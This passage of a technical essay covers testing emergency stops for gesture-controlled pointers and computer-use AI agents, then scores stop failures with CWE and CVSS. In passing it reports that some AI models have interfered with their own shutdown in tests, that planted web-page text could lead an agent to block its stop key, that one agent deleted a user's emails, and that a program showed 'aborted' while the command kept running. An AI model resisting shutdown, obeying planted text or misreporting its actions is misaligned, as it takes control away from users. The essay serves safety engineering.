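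| The recognition process freezes | Nothing, although the process still exists | The gate releases the button without the process's help |
| Someone unplugs a monitor | Coordinates on a screen that has gone | The gate releases the button and rejects further clicks there |

A repeated picture is the hardest fault to catch because frames keep arriving. Working cameras produce a little random noise, so a long run of identical pictures is a sign that the camera is stuck.

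A programmer can imitate a frozen process on Linux or macOS by sending it the SIGSTOP signal, which suspends the process without ending it. Killing the process is an easier test to pass because the operating system then closes its connections, which the gate can detect at once.

Some failures depend on which of two nearly simultaneous events comes first, such as the stop key and the start of a click. Joshi repeats stop tests for these failures 30 times. If the wrong order occurs in one run out of ten, 30 repeats have a 96% chance of revealing it. If it occurs in one out of 100, the chance is only 26%, and the programmer would need about 300 repeats to reach 95%. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause.

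### Timing the stop on a real desktop

The programmer next measures how long the pointer keeps moving after someone presses the real key. Filming the keyboard and screen together at 240 frames a second measures this to within about 4 milliseconds. The programmer can also log the events that reach an ordinary application, since a click may do harm without any visible movement.

A test of how long a stop takes should measure until the application receives its last event. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) divides an AI agent's step into four moments: the screen changes, the agent can observe the change, the agent commits to an action, and the application receives that action. A stop can come after the agent commits to a click but before the application receives it. If timing ends when the program reports "stopped", the result leaves out that click.

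The average stopping time hides the slowest presses, which matter most. Suppose 980 of 1,000 presses stop the pointer in 40 milliseconds and the other 20 take 2 seconds. The mean is 79 milliseconds and the 95th percentile is 40, which both look excellent, but the 99th percentile and the worst case are 2 seconds. At 400 pixels a second, the pointer travels 16 pixels after a typical press and 800 after a slow one. A report should therefore give the high percentiles and the worst case along with the mean.

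Leaving out failed attempts distorts the figures further. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) measures how long agents take to complete whole tasks. If someone cuts a run off, it counts the time up to the cutoff, and it requires success rates to be reported next to the times. The equivalent for a stop is to record "still moving after 10 seconds" as a failure and report it separately.

If a stop key works 300 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. That estimate holds only for conditions like those in the test, so the programmer should press the key during a video call, with the processor fully loaded, with a dialog box open and with an administrator's window in front.

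Above all, a stop should be tested while the pointer is out of control. In *Mouse stuck in loop*, a post to the mailing list of the automation tool Sikuli, Eric G wrote that he couldn't use Sikuli's abort shortcut, Shift+Alt+C, during an infinite loop of clicks. He asked whether he could have PyAutoGUI's corner fail-safe instead. The post doesn't establish why the shortcut failed, but testing it while the program was idle would probably have missed the problem.

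### Interrupting an agent in mid-task

A stop can reach an AI agent while the model is choosing an action, while a command is running or while a request for approval is waiting on the screen. Joshi recommends testing the stop in each phase and checking afterwards that no new action has started and no command is still running. Open requests for approval also have to disappear. Otherwise the user could click "Allow" after the stop, and the agent would carry out the step.

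Joshi's own program, Crewroom, failed part of this test. In the mode that runs a single task from the command line, Joshi pressed Ctrl+C during a 30-second command, and the program immediately displayed a message that the command was "aborted before completion". The command still ran to its end and had its full effect in all three attempts, so checking only the on-screen message would have missed the failure.

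Crewroom met 11 of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist and failed 14. Joshi did not test the other five. Nobody else checked the scores, but the failures are more believable than the passes because developers have little reason to invent failures in their own programs. The scores cover only one program, so they don't show how common these failures are in others.

It must also be possible to cancel an action that the model has already chosen. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes NightWatch, a program that watches the screen while an agent is thinking. In a colour-matching game, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have hit an orange square. It did this automatically, but a stop key could discard a waiting click in the same way.

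Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested whether agents can take in a change of instructions halfway through. They ran six models on 165 tasks on websites such as a forum and an online shop. Each agent began with an incomplete or mistaken request. At 60% of the length of an earlier run of the same task, a message added, corrected or withdrew a detail. The table shows the results for added details, with totals calculated from the paired outcomes that Zou and colleagues report:

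| Model | Tasks completed without the message | Tasks completed with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 of 165 | 91 of 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 |

All six models clearly used the new information, but even the best completed only 55% of the tasks. Some of the tasks may have been too hard. In this comparison, agents in the uninterrupted runs received only the incomplete request, so we can't tell how many tasks an agent would have completed with full instructions from the start. Newer models may do better.

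The agent made most of its adjustment within about ten actions of the message. At one action every three seconds, that is half a minute, which is acceptable when a user adds a detail but far too long for an emergency stop. Zou and colleagues never asked the agent to halt, and their messages always arrived between two actions. Their results are still a reason not to rely on a typed message in an emergency, as Summer Yue had to with OpenClaw, because a message that reaches the model may not change what it does.

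Other tests disturb the desktop around the agent. *ENVS* (2026) introduces OSWorld-Noisy, which imitates a second person using the computer by adding notifications, dialog boxes and changes of the active window. These disturbances never send clicks or key presses to windows they didn't open, and the agent can always recover, so they measure how well it copes with a busy desktop. Testing a stop would require more disruptive disturbances, such as a dialog box that captures the stop key.

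### Trials with people who aren't waiting for a fault

The tests so far don't include the person's reaction, and volunteers who are waiting for a fault react too quickly to represent ordinary users.

A more realistic trial might lend the gesture mouse to 30 people for a week, on computers with dummy files and accounts. At a random moment, the program would cause one fault, such as a drifting pointer. Participants would have to agree beforehand to unexpected faults without knowing when or whether one would come. People watch more closely after a fault, so only the first one gives a clean result. The trial would be expensive because each person's week yields only one measurement.

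The researchers should time each person from the start of the fault to the last unwanted event, and count anyone who never notices as a failure. They should also count needless stops, because people will eventually disable a key they keep hitting by accident. They could give half the participants a silent fault, such as a single wrong click, to find out how many people stop a program that doesn't look broken.

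Even if all 30 participants in a trial stop the pointer, as many as one in ten similar users might still fail to. The result is also weak evidence about people unlike the participants, so the trial has to include people who depend on the product.

### How machine builders validate a stop

In a factory, the emergency stop is a chain that runs from the button through the wiring and control logic to the switch that cuts the motor's power. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, rates the whole chain at one of five performance levels, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. ISO 13850 requires at least level c for an emergency stop, which means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours.

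Engineers calculate how often a stop will fail dangerously, because testing alone would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that a stop meets level c, one machine would have to run for a million hours, or 114 years, without a dangerous failure. The calculation accounts for how often the parts fail, whether a second channel can take over, how many faults the system detects by itself, and how well the design prevents common-cause failures. Engineers then check the calculation against the actual machine, partly by introducing faults, such as a disconnected wire or a short-circuited contact, to see whether the machine still stops.

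These calculations suit parts that wear out, such as switches. A programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. ISO 13849 therefore sets rules for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing software. A company can't justify claiming level c for a gesture mouse by showing that its stop key worked 3,000 times, especially when the key depends on an ordinary computer not designed for safety.

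Programmers can more easily copy the practice of regularly testing the real button. Suppose a stop key develops a hidden fault about once every five years, perhaps because an update gives its shortcut to another program. By the approximation used earlier, the share of time the key is out of order is half the failure rate times the interval between tests. That is about 10% if the user tests the key once a year and less than 1% if the user tests it monthly.

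The gesture mouse could offer this test every month and after each system update. It would move the pointer in a slow circle over an empty window and prompt the user to press the stop key. If the pointer kept moving, the gate would end the test after a few seconds and keep the gesture mouse off until someone repaired the stop.

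## When a missing or broken stop counts as a security flaw

A tester who finds that a stop key doesn't work can report it as an ordinary bug or as a security vulnerability. The label affects how soon users get a fix, because companies tend to release security updates for vulnerabilities but may leave other bugs for the next version.

A vulnerability lets someone cross a boundary they have no right to cross, such as the one between a website and a visitor's computer, while a safety defect can do harm without an attacker. Some flaws are both, and a safety defect can easily be more dangerous than a vulnerability.

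### Three flaws in a gesture mouse

Suppose a gesture mouse sometimes computes an invalid number when the camera loses track of the hand, and the pointer jumps to the edge of the screen and clicks. This is a safety defect rather than a security flaw, because anyone who could stand in front of the camera and trigger the jump on purpose could already move the pointer by raising a finger.

A reviewer might treat an arithmetic fault as a vulnerability if the program accepts hand positions from a guest's phone and promises to keep the guest's pointer on one monitor. An invalid number that moves the pointer onto the other monitor would let the guest bypass that restriction.

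Suppose any web page can switch gesture control on because the program doesn't check where the request came from. Websites aren't authorized to do this, so the flaw is a vulnerability even if no harm follows. Reviewers could still disagree about its severity. One may call it a nuisance because the page can't access the camera feed or move the user's hand. Another may reply that the off setting was the only protection for people who never wanted gesture control, and the page can remove that protection.

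In the third case, the program can block the key that is meant to stop it. A gesture mouse that does this by accident, perhaps because it uses the same shortcut for something else, has a safety defect. If an AI agent controls the mouse, text planted in a web page might get the agent to block the key. That makes the flaw a vulnerability, because a stranger could use it to prolong the agent's control.

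Reviewers are most likely to disagree about this third flaw. The agent runs in the user's account, where any program may claim a shortcut, so one reviewer could say it crossed no security boundary. Another could say the maker created a boundary by telling users the key would always work. The second view is more convincing if the maker advertises the key as an emergency stop, because users then rely on that promise when they hand over the mouse. In some tests, AI models have interfered with their own shutdown, so this flaw deserves attention even when no outsider is involved.

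### What the weakness classes cover

Reviewers often label a flaw with an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The wording of three CWE entries fits stops and defaults less well than the entries' names suggest.

MITRE's *CWE-1188* covers insecure defaults that are "intended to be changed by the product's installer, administrator, or maintainer". If a company ships a gesture mouse that is on as soon as someone installs it, and wants everybody to use gesture control, it doesn't intend anyone to change the default, so on a literal reading the entry doesn't apply. Many reviewers would probably use it anyway, since MITRE is concerned with developers who leave a product insecure for convenience and rely on somebody else to secure it. The entry doesn't fit the web-page flaw at all, because that program is off by default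 and the mistake is in who can turn it on.

MITRE's *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely", has listed "Failing Open" as an alternative term since October 2026. It covers products designed to respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. For example, the gate that checks a gesture mouse's events might let every event through when it can't read its settings file. MITRE says this usually happens because designers want the product to "fail functional" to reduce administration and support costs.

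A secure state can differ from a safe one. A door that locks when the power fails keeps intruders out, but it can trap people in a fire. A gate that blocks all input after an error is secure, but it could leave someone who communicates by gaze unable to call for help. A robot that keeps its last speed when it loses contact with its controller is unsafe, but CWE-636 applies only if that state also makes the robot less secure. CWE-636 is broad, so MITRE asks reviewers to look for a more specific entry first.

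MITRE's *CWE-693*, on the failure of protection mechanisms, concerns defence against "directed attacks", so it does not cover the jumping pointer when no attacker is involved. The entry distinguishes mechanisms that are missing, insufficient or ignored. The mechanism is missing if a gesture mouse has no stop, and insufficient if the agent can block the stop key. It is ignored if the key works for gestures but the developer forgot to connect it to voice control.

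MITRE tells people not to label real vulnerabilities with CWE-693 because it is too general, but GCVE's *CWE-693*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 1,377 vulnerabilities labeled with it. The narrower entries beneath it are more useful. "Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity" describes the web-page flaw, since the program never checked who sent the request. "Improper Isolation or Compartmentalization" fits the blocked stop key. A third entry covers recognition systems that an attacker can deceive with altered input, such as a doctored picture that a hand tracker mistakes for a raised finger.

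### Scoring the web-page flaw

A weakness class identifies the kind of mistake but not its severity. To rate severity, most of the industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports security response teams, published the version 4.0 specification as *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). The base score depends on five questions about how hard the attack is, three about harm to the vulnerable program, and three about harm to anything else, which CVSS calls the subsequent system.

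Here the vulnerable program is the gesture mouse, and the subsequent system is the rest of the computer. A reviewer might answer as follows:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Network | Any website can send the request |
| Does the attacker have to defeat a protection? | Low complexity | The program has no check to get around |
| Does the attack need special conditions? | None | It works whenever the program is running |
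| What rights does the attacker need? | None | The attacker has no account on the computer |
| What does the user have to do? | Passive | Visiting the page is enough |
| Does the program leak information? | None | The page receives no camera pictures |
| Can the attacker alter the program or its data? | Low | Only the on/off setting changes |
| Does the program stop working? | None | It keeps working |
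| Does the rest of the computer leak information? | None | The page learns nothing from it |
| Can the attack alter anything else? | Low | An unintended gesture may click in another app |
| Does anything else stop working? | None | Other apps keep running |

In the code of Debian's *CVSS::v4*, the calculation first sorts the answers into six groups and gives each group a severity level. It then looks up a score for that combination of levels and lowers it if the answers are milder than the worst ones at the same levels. The web-page flaw scores 5.3. The NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, uses the standard severity bands, in which 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium and 7.0 to 8.9 is High.

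Reviewers could disagree on several answers. If the gesture mouse communicates only with programs on the same computer, a reviewer may choose "Local" instead of "Network", which lowers the score to 4.8. If the user has to click something on the page, a reviewer may rate the interaction "Active", which makes the score 5.1. Both scores are still in the Medium band.

The rating for changes to the program matters more. A reviewer who regards the off setting as the program's whole protection could rate its loss "High" instead of "Low". This raises the score to 7.1, in the High severity range, even though the attack is the same. The specification partly supports the lower rating, because FIRST tells analysts to count only a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. Here that outcome is switching the program on, which the web page can do reliably, and not deleting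 a file, which would need the user's hand.

People also find it hard to decide what counts as harm to another system. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a forum post from the XWiki software project, a developer has trouble applying these questions to attacks in a web browser. For the gesture mouse, the score is 5.3 whether the harm to other apps is rated "Low" or "None".

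### When the pointer moves a robot

If the same program steered a robot arm instead of a pointer, switching it on could injure somebody. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* (CVSS 4.0) lets the supplier record this risk in a note on safety, and lets the organisation that uses the product enter its own safety value.

The supplier's note never changes the score. *Safety*, from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines its two main values by the categories of IEC 61508, the safety standard mentioned earlier. "Present" covers marginal, critical and catastrophic consequences, while "Negligible" covers the lowest category, which in the standard means minor injuries at worst. A flaw that could at worst make a robot bruise someone would therefore count as negligible.

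The user's safety value does change the score. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* reserves it for cases in which a person "can be predictably injured" if someone exploits the flaw. If the organisation with the robot arm enters this value for the web-page flaw, the score rises from 5.3 to about 8. A fast arm beside a workbench probably qualifies. It is harder to judge a case where someone relies on a desktop pointer to call a carer, because an injury would depend on whether they needed help at that moment.

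Most readers of a vulnerability notice never see this adjustment, because the NVD assesses only the basic questions. The robot's owner could find a score of 5.3 in the database and plan the repair accordingly. Earlier versions of CVSS caused similar trouble in hospitals. CVSS had been developed for office computer systems and didn't adequately reflect harm to patients, so MITRE wrote separate scoring guidance for medical devices under contract to the US Food and Drug Administration.

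A broader scale, CERT/CC's *Safety Impact*, also counts harm to the operator, the machine, the environment and public finances. Its top level, "Catastrophic", applies if any one of several conditions is met, including the death of several people or the total loss of the machine that the software belongs to. Taken literally, this would put a wrecked hobby robot in the same category as a factory accident that kills several people, so reviewers have to use judgement when applying the scale.

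CVSS scores only vulnerabilities. An invalid number could make a robot arm swing out and break somebody's wrist, but if no attacker can cause the fault, it gets no score. A company that decides what to repair first by CVSS alone would leave it until last. The company should keep a separate list of safety defects, ranked by how badly and how often they could hurt someone.

### How vendors draw the line

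Microsoft publishes its criteria for deciding whether a flaw in Windows gets a security update. It asks whether the flaw violates the goal of a *security boundary* or a security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If the answer to either question is no, Microsoft will by default consider fixing the flaw only in a later version.

A security boundary separates code and data that have different levels of trust. Microsoft's list of boundaries includes those between user accounts, login sessions and processes, and the one between a website and the rest of the computer. A component counts as a boundary only if Microsoft names it as one.

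Microsoft treats other protections as *defence in depth*, extra layers with known limitations. One of them is User Account Control, the prompt that asks for an administrator's consent before a system-wide change. Microsoft doesn't promise to fix ways around this prompt and pays no reward for finding them. The same goes for Controlled Folder Access, which is meant to keep malicious apps from changing protected folders.

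This matters for anyone who runs a stop program as administrator so that an agent can't close it with a click. If the agent gets past the consent prompt, Microsoft may not treat that as a flaw that needs a security update. The problem is worse if a gesture mouse runs as administrator, perhaps so that its user can operate installers, because Microsoft assumes that administrators control the security of the whole device and can switch protections off.

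The blocked stop key is a borderline case under these criteria. Microsoft's process boundary prevents one program from tampering with another's code and data without authorization, but a program that claims the stop program's shortcut may not have tampered with either. To protect the stop with a boundary named in the criteria, a designer has to put the agent in its own account or session and keep the stop outside it.

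Microsoft did this with the separate agent account in Windows, announcing that it would defend the agent's workspace under the same servicing criteria. An agent that broke out of its session and took over the user's pointer without permission would cross a boundary on Microsoft's list, but an agent that deleted a file in a folder the user had shared with it would not cross any.

A separate account also helps an investigator find out whether an attack took place. Microsoft wants people to be able to tell all of an agent's actions apart from the user's, and wants agents to produce logs that reveal any tampering. Without such a record, an investigator has little basis for deciding whether a deleted file in a shared account was the user's mistake, the agent's mistake or the work of a stranger.

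AI companies promise less when their agents work on the user's own desktop. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that computer use has a different "trust boundary" from the sandboxed command tool. Clicking the wrong button in an approved app would be a mistake inside that boundary. A report that Claude had controlled an app the user refused to approve would make a much stronger case for a security flaw, since approval is supposed to decide which apps Claude can control.

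OpenAI bans Codex from operating terminals or Codex itself for security reasons, so a way around the ban would look like a vulnerability. Whether a company pays for such a report depends on its bounty rules, but a vague promise makes any claim harder to prove. If a company promises only that "you can stop the task at any time," it's debatable whether a stop that takes four seconds breaks that promise. The same delay would clearly break a promise that "input ends within 200 milliseconds, even if the agent has frozen."

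### Published flaws

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, has had flaws of this kind. CVELogic's *CWE-636*, a page that collects published vulnerabilities, lists CVE-2026-53852 under the class for failing open. The flaw affected OpenClaw before version 2026.4.25 and let something bypass the limits on what it was allowed to do. Because this could widen the agent's control, it would have been a security problem even if every stop command worked. The right response for users was to install the newer version.

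Another advisory concerned OpenClaw's connection to Mattermost, a chat service for teams. According to GCVE's *CWE-636*, the code that handled incoming messages could "fall open" when information about the channel was missing. The database withdrew the entry in August 2026 because it duplicated another advisory. Such duplicates are a reason not to judge a product's safety by how many entries it has.

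A security flaw can do more harm when the software controls machinery. Exploit Intel's *CWE-1188* lists CVE-2023-6448, an insecure default in versions of VisiLogic before 9.9.00. VisiLogic is Unitronics software for programming industrial controllers, which can run pumps and other equipment. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and is listed as one that attackers are known to have exploited. The score appears to come from an older version of CVSS, so it can't be compared directly with the web-page flaw's 5.3. It is still good evidence that a default nobody changes can be a serious security flaw in itself.

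Neither product is a gesture mouse. Published vulnerabilities are also a poor guide to how common such flaws are. MITRE noted in 2008 that people rarely report design flaws publicly because these flaws are hard to fix. A missing stop is usually a design flaw, so many missing stops may never appear in a vulnerability database.

### Questions for a code change

Many of these flaws could enter a program through an ordinary change that nobody thinks of as security work. To catch them, a reviewer can ask whether the change alters who can start control or what is on by default, extends what the limits allow, or makes the stop depend more on the program it is meant to stop.

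A yes to any of these means that somebody should review the change for security, though it doesn't mean the change is wrong. The first two questions concern whether a stranger could cause unwanted control. The third concerns whether they could widen it, and the fourth whether they could prolong it. The table applies them to some invented changes:

| Change to the gesture mouse | What it affects | Security review? |
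|---|---|---|
| A phone app can switch gesture control on | Who can start control | Yes |
| After an update, the program returns to the state it was in before | The default after a restart | Yes |
| The program can now click in administrator windows | The reach of the limits | Yes |
| The stop key's code moves from the separate gate into the gesture program | The independence of the stop | Yes |
| Pointer movement becomes smoother | None of the four, if the stop acts after the smoothing | No, but someone should time the stop again |
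| The settings window gets new colours | None of the four | No |

Each of these changes may have a good reason. Moving the stop key's code saves memory and removes a program that can crash. A person who can only use gaze may need the program to come back on after an update. The reviewer has to ask what an attacker could do with the change, and whether another design would meet the same need. For the update, having the program come back armed instead of active would be enough.

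Small changes to key handling deserve particular suspicion. Claude Code stops the Esc press from reaching other applications so that prompt injections can't use it to close warnings. A developer who didn't know this might remove that protection by changing a line or two to fix a complaint about dialog boxes.

A change can also affect security by removing something, such as a check that looks redundant. The code should have a comment explaining what the check prevents and a test that fails without it.

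If a team flags every change, reviewers will soon approve changes without reading them, much as users do with frequent permission prompts. It is probably better to keep the stop, the limits and the on/off setting in a few small files and require a second reviewer only for those. This works if no other part of the program can inject input, which is another reason to send all events through a single gate.

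### When someone abuses the stop

If anyone can trigger a stop, anyone can use it to disrupt the system. Suppose a web page could switch the gesture mouse off instead of on. The attack is just as easy, but the program stops working completely until the user resets it, so the reviewer rates the loss of availability as High. The score is 7.1, compared with 5.3 for the page that switches the program on.

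This ranking is about right for somebody with no other way to use the computer. It seems backwards for somebody who also has an ordinary mouse, because losing gesture control for a minute matters less to them than having it start unasked. An organisation can adjust the final score to reflect how much a particular user depends on the system being available, as FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains.

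The latch that keeps a runaway machine from restarting also makes abuse worse, because an attacker needs to send only one signal and the program stays off after they have gone. In its severity ratings for server software, Microsoft treats an attack as less serious if the attacker has to keep connections open for the disruption to last.

The usual reply is that stopping should be easy and restarting restricted. A needless stop generally wastes some time, while a failed stop can destroy files or injure someone, so it makes sense to accept more needless stops. Requiring a password for an emergency stop would also break ISO's rule that a single action must be enough to trigger it.

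But restricting the restart doesn't protect against an attacker who can stop the program repeatedly. If a reset takes the user 15 seconds, the attacker can keep the mouse unusable by sending a stop signal every 15 seconds. The user may eventually turn the stop function off to get some work done, and the attacker could then begin a more serious attack with the stop disabled.

Who can use the stop can reasonably depend on distance. Anyone close enough to press a physical button should be able to do so without proving who they are, because few people are in the room and others can usually see who pressed it. A stop signal sent over a network should come from a device the owner has already paired. The device identifies itself, so the person holding it still needs only one press. If a paired phone starts sending false stops, the owner can disconnect it and still use the physical button.

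When an agent works in a group chat, it makes sense to let every member stop it, since the first person to notice a mistake may not be the owner, but to let only the owner restart it. A colleague could then halt an overnight job for no good reason, but the chat would show who did it. For a job that must not be interrupted, the owner could let fewer people stop the agent.

The reply holds only if the stopped state is safe, which isn't true of every machine. For instance, someone who can cut a humanoid robot's power remotely could make it fall on a person. CVSS allows for this, because the user's safety value also applies to a loss of availability. The remote stop for such a robot should start a controlled crouch, and the control that cuts power immediately should be placed where its operator can see who is nearby.
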